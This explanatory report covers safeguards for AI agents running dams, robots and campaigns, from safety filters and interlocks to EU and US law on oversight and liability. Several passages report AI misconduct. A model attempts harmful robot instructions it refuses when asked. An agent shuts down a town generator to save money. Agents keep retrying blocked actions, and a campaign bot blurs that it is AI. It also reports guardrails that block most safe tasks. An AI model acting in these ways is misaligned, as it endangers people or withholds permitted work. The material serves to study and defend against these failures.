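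A reviewer's responsibility for a bad decision should depend on what they could have done to stop it. If a council gives a dam engineer 1,000 requests to review in an eight-hour shift, the engineer has about 29 seconds for each, and the council deserves much of the blame for what gets through. After an accident, investigators could check how many requests the engineer had previously refused and how the council had responded.

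## Which technical limits can stop a harmful action before it is carried out?

A program can check every command in a fraction of a second and, unlike a human reviewer, never gets tired. Engineers therefore put several automatic limits between an agent and a machine, so that a harmful command has to get past all of them. These limits work best when the danger is measurable, as with the height of water behind a dam.

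### Permissions and caps

The simplest limit is not to give the agent the means to do harm. If the dam's agent only advises councillors, it needs to read the gauges but doesn't need a connection to the gates. Nagaraja and colleagues treat a robot's language model as an untrusted adviser and never assume that its output is safe or correct. On that view, permissions belong in the software that carries out commands, not in the agent's instructions. Withholding a password is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it, because a confused agent can ignore instructions.

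An agent that operates the gates needs access to them, but the council could limit how fast it changes the release. Suppose the agent may change the release by at most 10 cubic metres per second every ten minutes. A mistaken command to go from 20 to 80 would then take about an hour, and the engineer might notice the river rising in that time. The cap would also slow a correct response to a flash flood. Similarly, a spending limit of $500 a day would cap the loss from bad purchases at $500 a day, whatever caused them.

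The number of retries also needs a limit. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a check that compares each action proposed by a computer-operating agent with the user's instruction and the current screen, and blocks actions that are unsafe or unrelated to the task. The agent receives a short explanation and can propose something else, but only a fixed number of times. If a check misses a harmful action 5% of the time and its errors are independent, an agent that keeps proposing harmful actions has a 64% chance of getting one through in 20 attempts, compared with 14% in three.

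### A trial in simulation

Engineers can find some mistakes before an agent controls real equipment. Fourteen gates separate Ringkøbing Fjord, on the Danish west coast, from the North Sea, and people decide when to open them. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026) built a computer model of the fjord and had a learning program practise on it. Practising on the real gates could have flooded houses or dried out nesting sites.

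In three simulated three-day test periods, the learned controllers always kept the water level within its 25 cm safe range. A simple controller based on the operators' guidelines did so only 63% to 82% of the time, though the level never went more than 2 cm outside the range. The learned controllers also moved the gates more often, which wears the gates out.

The researchers tested the controllers on the same model used to train them, so the tests couldn't reveal problems that the model leaves out. The model assumes a flat water surface, but strong wind can push water to one end of the fjord and make sensor readings differ by 70 cm. It also uses average monthly inflow from streams, which excludes extreme rain. Simulation can still identify controllers that are probably not ready for use, but those that pass may fail in a storm.

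### The mathematics of a safety filter

The simplest runtime monitors only block unsafe commands, as the safety program at the Korean plant did. A safety filter can also replace a dangerous command with the closest safe one. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain a widely used way to build one. In its simplest form, it needs these quantities:

- **x** is the state of the system, which at the dam is the water level.
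- **h(x)** is the safety margin. It is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At the dam, it is the distance in metres from the water surface up to the safe limit.
- **t** is time, in hours.
- **dh/dt** is the rate at which the margin changes. It is negative when the margin is shrinking.
- **a** is a positive number that sets how quickly the margin may shrink.

The filter allows a command only if:

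dh/dt ≥ −a·h

If a is 0.1 per hour, the water may rise no faster than 10% of the remaining room per hour. The permitted rate therefore falls as the water gets higher, and reaches zero at the limit. If the rule applied only at the limit, the gates might not be able to stop the rise in time.

Suppose the dam's reservoir has a surface of 1,000,000 square metres and the water is 0.5 metres below the limit.

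1. The level may rise by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 metres an hour.
2. Over the whole surface, that is 50,000 cubic metres an hour, or about 13.9 cubic metres a second. This is the most by which inflow may exceed release.
3. If the river brings in 100 cubic metres a second, the gates must release at least 100 − 13.9 = 86.1.

The filter changes the agent's commands only as much as the rule requires. It raises a proposed release of 60 to 86.1 and leaves a proposed release of 95 unchanged.

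The rule also helps if the water rises above the limit, perhaps because of a measurement error. At 0.1 metres over, h is −0.1, so dh/dt must be at least 0.01, which means the level must fall by at least a centimetre an hour. The required rate shrinks as the water gets closer to the limit.

### When no command is safe

Now suppose that releasing more than 80 cubic metres a second would flood the town. The filter requires a release of at least 86.1, so no command can meet both limits.

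*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test for whether any available action can satisfy the safety rule. The test adds up the most that each actuator can contribute to safety and compares the total with what the rule requires. If the dam has four gates and each can release 20 without flooding the town, the total is 80, which is less than the rule requires. General-purpose software can fail to find a safe action even when one exists, so the test helps operators distinguish a software fault from a real shortage of safe options.

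The choice then returns to people, because the calculation can determine how long they have but not whose property to put at risk. If they release 80, the water still rises by 7.2 centimetres an hour and reaches the limit in just under seven hours. They could evacuate the lowest streets and release more, or hold the release at 80 and hope that the rain stops.

Autenrieb and colleagues also point out that having a safe command available now doesn't guarantee having one later. Suppose the water had been a full metre below the limit, with the same inflow. The rule would have required a release of only 72.2, which the town can withstand. But if the agent had released only the required minimum, the filter would have approved every command until, about three hours later, that minimum passed 80.

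A better filter also checks whether a backup plan would still work. At the dam, the plan might be to release 80 until the storm ends. If the forecast inflow is 100 for 12 hours, the water will rise by 0.86 metres even under that plan, so the agent would have to lower the water before the storm to leave at least that much room.

### Backup controllers, interlocks and stop buttons

The US Air Force Test Pilot School helped test a filter of this kind on a modified F-16 fighter jet. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft switched to a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. When the aircraft is far from any limit, the pilot has full control. As the predicted margin to a limit shrinks, the software mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre and, if necessary, takes over completely.

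The tests covered 14 scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and flight area. The aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot tried to break them. The developers designed the software to supervise AI pilots too, but a human was flying in these tests.

A backup controller should be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. In the design that Du and Chan recommend, a fast conventional controller keeps the equipment stable, and a language model only adjusts the controller's targets occasionally. If the model fails to respond, the last targets stay in force. That would usually be fine for heating an office, but at the dam it could leave the gates at settings chosen before a storm. The backup controller there would need to calculate the required release itself.

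An interlock is a device that makes an action physically impossible under certain conditions. A microwave oven, for example, can't run with its door open. A steel stop on the dam's gates could prevent them from releasing more than 80 cubic metres a second. It would work despite any software error, but it would also block an engineer who had evacuated the town and needed to release 86.

Interlocks with their own wiring also avoid a weakness of software checks, which may stop working at the same moment as the agent if they run on its computer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, warns that failures in shared memory, power or sensing can disable both an agent and its safeguards.

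Finally, people need a way to stop the machine, and cutting the power isn't always safe. An electric saw soon stops without power, but a robot arm without brakes may drop what it is holding, and a fighter jet whose flight computers lose power may crash. If the dam loses power, its gates stay where they are while the river keeps filling the reservoir.

The safe state can also depend on circumstances. Closed dam gates are safe in a dry August but dangerous in a storm. A stop button at the dam should therefore disconnect the agent and start the backup controller, and the agent should be unable to cancel the stop.

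### Checking what a robot has been asked to do

Limits on speed or water level can't stop an action that is dangerous only because of the objects involved. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm. The instructions included putting a knife in a toy basket and putting chocolate on a cat's food platter. The control software limited how fast and how far the arm could move, but the arm can put a knife in a toy basket without exceeding either limit.

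The model attempted all 15 harmful instructions and completed four. It failed at the other 11 because it handled the objects badly. Grover then showed the same model the images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. This time it declined all 15, and it accepted all 15 harmless instructions used for comparison.

The model could evidently recognise the danger, but the control software prompted it only for the next movement. Adding a safety question before the first movement would add little overhead. However, 15 refusals out of 15 are consistent with a true refusal rate as low as 80%. Grover also tested the question only on recorded images, so nobody knows whether it would catch a danger that appears halfway through a task.

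*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, April 2026) introduces SafeGate, which uses a language model and fixed rules to check commands before a robot acts on them. The model lists possible hazards based on the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. The software matches each hazard to a library of known hazards. Fixed rules then reject the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, ask a person if important information is missing or a hazard isn't in the library, and otherwise let the robot proceed.

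Approved commands come with conditions that the robot must meet while it works, such as keeping a hot drink away from a child. If it violates a condition, a runtime monitor stops it and rejects all further actions.

The researchers compared SafeGate with two earlier robot safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two language models that judged each command directly. In the table, "blocked" means that the system rejected the task or referred it to a person.

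| System | Unsafe tasks blocked (of 100) | Safe tasks blocked (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 100 | 6 |
| SELP | 74 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 61 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 73 |

SafeGate did best, but its developers created the test tasks and the first version of the hazard library, so it might do worse on commands that others wrote. The two language models are also old. A perfect score on 100 tasks doesn't prove that a system never fails, because one that misses 3% of unsafe tasks would still catch 100 in a row about 5% of the time.

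SafeGate blocked 6 of 83 safe tasks, and that error rate matters more in ordinary use, where safe commands are far more common. If a robot receives 1,000 commands a day and 10 are harmful, a check with SafeGate's error rates would stop all 10, along with about 72 of the 990 safe ones. If the check refers most of these blocked commands to a person, that person may soon start approving them without much thought.

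*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six robot guardrails in a simulated home. The one that stopped harmful instructions most often also blocked 91% of safe ones and made safe tasks take more than four times as long. None of the six was best at all three of safety, usefulness and speed.

An owner can at least choose this trade-off openly. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake: 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear and safe one, and 1 for asking an unnecessary question. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, because a person who insists might get the robot to carry it out. Suppose an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and safe and 10% likely to be unsafe. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for going ahead and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, so the robot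 should ask.

In tests with three small language models, CATWAY carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. It also carried out only 72% of clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the models received a plain prompt. But the plain prompt let through only one unsafe instruction in 852 decisions across six model set-ups, so CATWAY had very little room to improve safety in this test. The tests used written instructions, and no robot moved.

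### Wrong sensors and missing hazards

Even a correct safety rule can fail if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the dam's inflow reading is 100 cubic metres a second when the true figure is 120. The filter will approve a release of 86.1, and the water will rise by about 12 centimetres an hour instead of the permitted 5. If the level gauge also reads 70 centimetres too low, as could happen in the Danish fjord, the water may be 20 centimetres over the limit when the filter calculates that it is 50 centimetres below. A second gauge elsewhere on the reservoir or a wider margin would help.

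A published guarantee may also depend on assumptions that don't hold for a real machine. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that some apparent demonstrations of safe robots used simplified systems whose physics already made them safe, so even a crude rule would have prevented collisions. A heavy robot that needs two metres to stop is a much harder test.

The filter also protects only against dangers that someone included in h(x). The dam's filter receives no information about a canoeist just below the gates, so it would allow a sudden release even if the water would drown the canoeist. Engineers could add a rule about canoeists, but they can't list everything that might be in a river. SafeGate refers unlisted hazards to a person, but only if its language model detects them. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) suggests that a robot that can do many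 kinds of tasks needs a safety check with equally broad understanding. Such a check would probably need its own large AI model, which could make mistakes similar to the robot's.

### Why political harm has no agreed h(x)

The dam's filter works because engineers can measure the water, agree on a dangerous level and calculate how a gate will affect it, none of which is possible for political harm.

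A campaign agent's messages might change how people vote, but honest campaigns also try to do that, so h(x) can't simply be the number of voters who keep their original opinion. It could instead measure how well informed voters are or how much they trust elections, but people disagree about how to measure either and how much would be enough. Researchers also can't predict what effect one message will have, or how much of that effect will last.

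Whoever chose the formula would also gain power over public debate. A government that defined the safe state as "public order" could use the filter to block its critics. Even at the Danish fjord, the engineers had to decide how much weight to give fish, boats and wear on the gates, a choice Kristjansen and colleagues call "a political matter".

Some of the simpler limits still transfer, because they restrict what an agent does without judging its politics:

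- **Permissions:** An agent that summarises residents' letters doesn't need the council's mailing list.
- **Relevance checks:** If that agent tries to text voters anyway, a check like OSGuard's could block the action as unrelated to its task.
- **Message caps:** The dam's agent might be able to warn 20 households by itself but need an official's approval to warn the whole town.
- **Spending caps:** A campaign could give its agent a fixed daily budget for texts and advertisements.

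Caps on how many posts or messages AI agents can send need to apply to the person or organisation behind the agents. If a platform allows 50 posts a day from each account, an operator with 1,000 accounts can publish 50,000 a day. Caps also don't restrict content, so an agent could stay within its limit and still give the wrong polling date in every message.

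## Which laws require a human decision, disclosure or a safety check?

Laws can make precautions compulsory for every campaign, company and public body, instead of leaving each to decide. The European Union has some of the broadest such laws. AI agents that talk to people there must already disclose that they are AI, but the requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI does not begin until December 2027.

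### What applies in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to National Law Review, an amendment postponing them took effect six days earlier. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, which made compliance costlier than expected.

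The table combines dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with those of other EU laws.

| EU requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Limits on fully automated decisions about individuals | Since May 2018 |
| Labels on political advertisements | Since October 2025 |
| AI systems must identify themselves to people | Since 2 August 2026 |
| New liability rules for defective products, including software | To products sold after 9 December 2026 |
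| Human oversight of AI in listed high-risk uses, such as elections and critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

Companies can keep selling some AI systems after the deadline without meeting the high-risk rules. For example, a company that sells one AI pump controller to a private waterworks in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones under this exemption unless it significantly changes the design. The company therefore has a reason to avoid redesigning the controller, even if a new design would be safer.

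### When a person must be able to intervene

The AI Act's main rule on human checkpoints is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret and overrule its output, stay aware of automation bias, and stop the system safely. The article does not require a person to approve every action, so a human on the loop can be enough. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

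These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission gives examples for elections in *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and for utilities and transport in *Critical Infrastructure*.

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that persuades voters to support a candidate | Yes |
| App that matches a voter's views to a party | Yes |
| Software that drafts slogans for campaign staff to review and send | No |
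| Neutral chatbot that gives polling times | No |
| System that adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| System that links water levels to lock controls to protect road traffic | Yes |
| System that warns grid operators of a possible outage | No |

For elections, a system's classification depends on its purpose and on whether voters see its output. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the pro-democracy group EPD, points out that this leaves the status of general-purpose chatbots unclear. The Commission's draft guidelines suggest that a chatbot without safeguards against giving voting advice could count as high-risk, but do not state this as a clear rule. This matters because the Yale study found that these chatbots often recommend a candidate when users ask. The Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

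The infrastructure examples mostly exclude systems that only advise people. The Commission reasons that a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. But such a system could also fail to detect a real danger, and an operator who relies on it could then miss the danger too.

The July amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely to improve performance or efficiency. The high-risk rules might therefore not cover the agent that shut down the town's generator to save money, even though its command left the town at risk of a blackout.

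The dam's agent would be a borderline case because the Act's list covers road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but doesn't mention flood protection. Advice to councillors on flood policy isn't on the list at all. Under a provision quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, even a listed system can be exempt if it does not materially influence a decision. This exemption can cover software that sorts court claims by type, but not software that recommends whether a court should accept a claim.

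Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as stopping their benefits. An organisation may make such decisions only if a law authorises them, a contract makes them necessary or the person explicitly agrees. If the decision relies on a contract or the person's agreement, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

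An agency might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official click "approve" on automated decisions. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. But the article sets no minimum time for an official's review.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states dropped the change from an early draft of their position. They agreed a final position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its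 own position. The existing article applies until those negotiations finish.

### Must a campaign's texting agent identify itself?

In the EU, an AI agent that texts people must identify itself as AI from the start of the first conversation, unless this is already obvious. This duty applies to whoever provides the agent under their own name, such as a software company or a campaign that built its own. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

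The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an agent should disclose whom it is acting for. They are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. If a campaign worker properly reviews each AI-drafted reply and sends it personally, the voter is dealing with a human and the disclosure duty does not apply. The duty still applies if the worker merely has the chance to intervene.

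The EU's political advertising regulation separately requires campaign advertisements to name their sponsor and the election they concern. It also restricts the use of personal data to target people online, and it bars most sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election. A texting agent might therefore have to disclose that it is AI and who is paying for its messages.

In most US states, a campaign's AI agent doesn't have to disclose that it is an AI. CBS News tested a demonstration bot that introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which could easily describe a person. When asked whether it was a campaign worker, it called itself a "digital assistant". Ace Parsi's campaign in West Virginia chose to tell voters at the start that they were texting with a chatbot.

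In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law, so callers generally need consent before using one to call a mobile phone. The recording must identify who is responsible for the call, but that requirement does not cover disclosing that the voice is AI-generated. That year, the Federal Election Commission declined to write special rules for AI in campaign advertising. It said that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

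California's 2019 bot law prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. However, the law was written for websites, apps and social networks, so it may not cover ordinary text messages.

Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files. Such labels help people judge what they are reading, but they don't make the content accurate. China's personal information law also lets people refuse a decision made only by automated means if it has a major effect on their rights.

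### Approval, incident reports and recalls

Safety laws for machines can apply before a sale, after an accident, or both. In the EU, manufacturers must assess a robot's risks and declare that it meets safety requirements before selling it. They can assess most machines themselves. In January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will replace an older law and require an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions depend on self-learning software.

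The July amendment exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements so that manufacturers don't have to follow two sets of rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These will include human oversight, record-keeping and incident reporting.

Much of the detail is in technical standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for robots that assist people. The standards are voluntary, but a product that follows one the EU officially recognises is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standards deal mainly with hazards such as crushing, excessive force and failure to stop, so they would do little about instructions like those in Grover's test.

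European authorities must approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. US manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can investigate afterwards. States can add requirements, such as California's permits for driverless cars. A check before sale can catch a fault before it causes an accident, but the company may change the car's software many times after the check.

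Incident reports help regulators detect problems that tests missed. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if it may have caused a death, and two days if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

A US manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must notify the regulator within five working days and fix the defect free of charge. A robotaxi recall can be just a software update, as in Waymo's recall over school buses.

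### Who pays when an agent injures someone?

Suppose the dam is in the EU. The council bought the dam's agent from a software company in 2027 and operates it. The agent proposes opening a gate too far, and the duty engineer approves the command after reading only the agent's summary. The resulting flood breaks a camper's leg, costing the camper €40,000 in treatment and lost wages.

- **The developer:** Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the camper wouldn't have to prove that the software company was careless, only that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. If the fault lay in a language model from another company, the camper might be able to claim against that company too.
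- **The operator:** The camper could argue that the council was negligent, for example because it had left a gauge broken or given the engineer too little time. If the council had switched off a limit on gate movements against the developer's instructions, the developer could argue that its product wasn't defective.
- **The user:** The engineer made the final choice, but employers usually have to pay for careless mistakes their employees make at work.

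If a court held both the developer and the council liable, the camper could normally recover the full €40,000 from either, and the two would then divide the cost. If their shares were 60% and 40%, the developer would pay €24,000 and the council €16,000. The camper would still need evidence of what went wrong, which might exist only in the developer's logs. Under the directive, courts can therefore order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some complex cases.

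Under the negligence law of New South Wales, Australia, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, liability depends partly on whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Flooding is obviously foreseeable when an agent controls a dam, so the council could not easily defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted the agent's exact command. The court would also weigh the burden of a precaution, such as a second gauge, against the seriousness of the harm.

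US courts are still deciding how existing law applies to AI companies. In 2024, a federal court allowed a claim to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent, which could make Workday directly liable. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

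Lawmakers could instead make whoever deploys an agent pay for any harm it causes, even if they took reasonable care. Victims could then claim more easily, and deployers would have a strong reason to prevent accidents. Blycha and colleagues warn that this could discourage organisations from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure against the risk.

### Three proposals in Congress

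Members of the US Congress have made three main proposals on the most capable AI models. As of 4 December 2026, none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

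These proposals focus on models and their developers. Even if a powerful model passes a federal evaluation, a campaign could use it to text voters without telling them that the messages come from AI.

### Who can escape the rules?

Laws can be hard to enforce against the foreign operators they cover. The AI Act covers providers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. It also covers a foreign organisation that posts a deepfake on the open internet and foresees its use in the EU. But a government agency that runs fake accounts from abroad is unlikely to label them or pay a European fine. Platforms can remove the accounts, though the Act does not make them responsible merely for carrying someone else's content.

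Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create another gap. The disclosure rules apply to a complete open-source chatbot but not to the bare model inside it. The European Commission only encourages developers to add transparency features to these models. Whoever builds an agent from one must make the agent disclose that it is an AI. An honest company may comply, but the operators of an AI swarm have a strong incentive not to. Private individuals also don't have to label deepfakes they make for purely personal, non-professional purposes, even if they share them on social media.

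A law can also require a reviewer without requiring evidence that the review works. Article 14 requires developers to make effective oversight possible, and another article requires organisations to give overseers suitable training and authority. Neither sets a minimum share of harmful actions that a reviewer must catch. An office could train its staff, install a stop button and write good instructions, and its reviewers could still approve almost everything. Regulators could close this gap by requiring offices to insert known errors into ordinary work and report how many their reviewers catch.

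Much of the law also depends on companies assessing their own risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Of the largest 100, 32% did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human intentions. Companies may be managing risks that they don't disclose, but outsiders can check little of this.

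### When safety rules cause delay

Strict rules can also lead to deaths if they delay a machine that is safer than what people use now. To take invented figures, suppose a robotaxi system would prevent 100 injuries a year and a safety review takes six months. The delay leads to 50 injuries that the system would have prevented. Now suppose the system has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would injure 1,000 people, and the review would certainly find it. The review prevents 100 injuries on average, so the delay is worthwhile. If the chance of a fault is only 2%, the review prevents 20 injuries on average and does more harm than good. The best length for a review therefore depends on how dangerous both the new system and the existing one are.

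Public services can face the same problem. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a translation tool that helps transport staff and drivers understand one another. A mistranslated warning could be dangerous, but if compliance costs stop a small city from buying the tool, its drivers may have no translation at all.

Part of the EU's difficulty was that companies faced a deadline before the standards were ready, which is a better argument for preparing rules well than for having none. The July amendment also allows more testing of high-risk AI products in real conditions before sale, with safeguards. A manufacturer could therefore gather evidence about a robot's safety while still working towards full approval.
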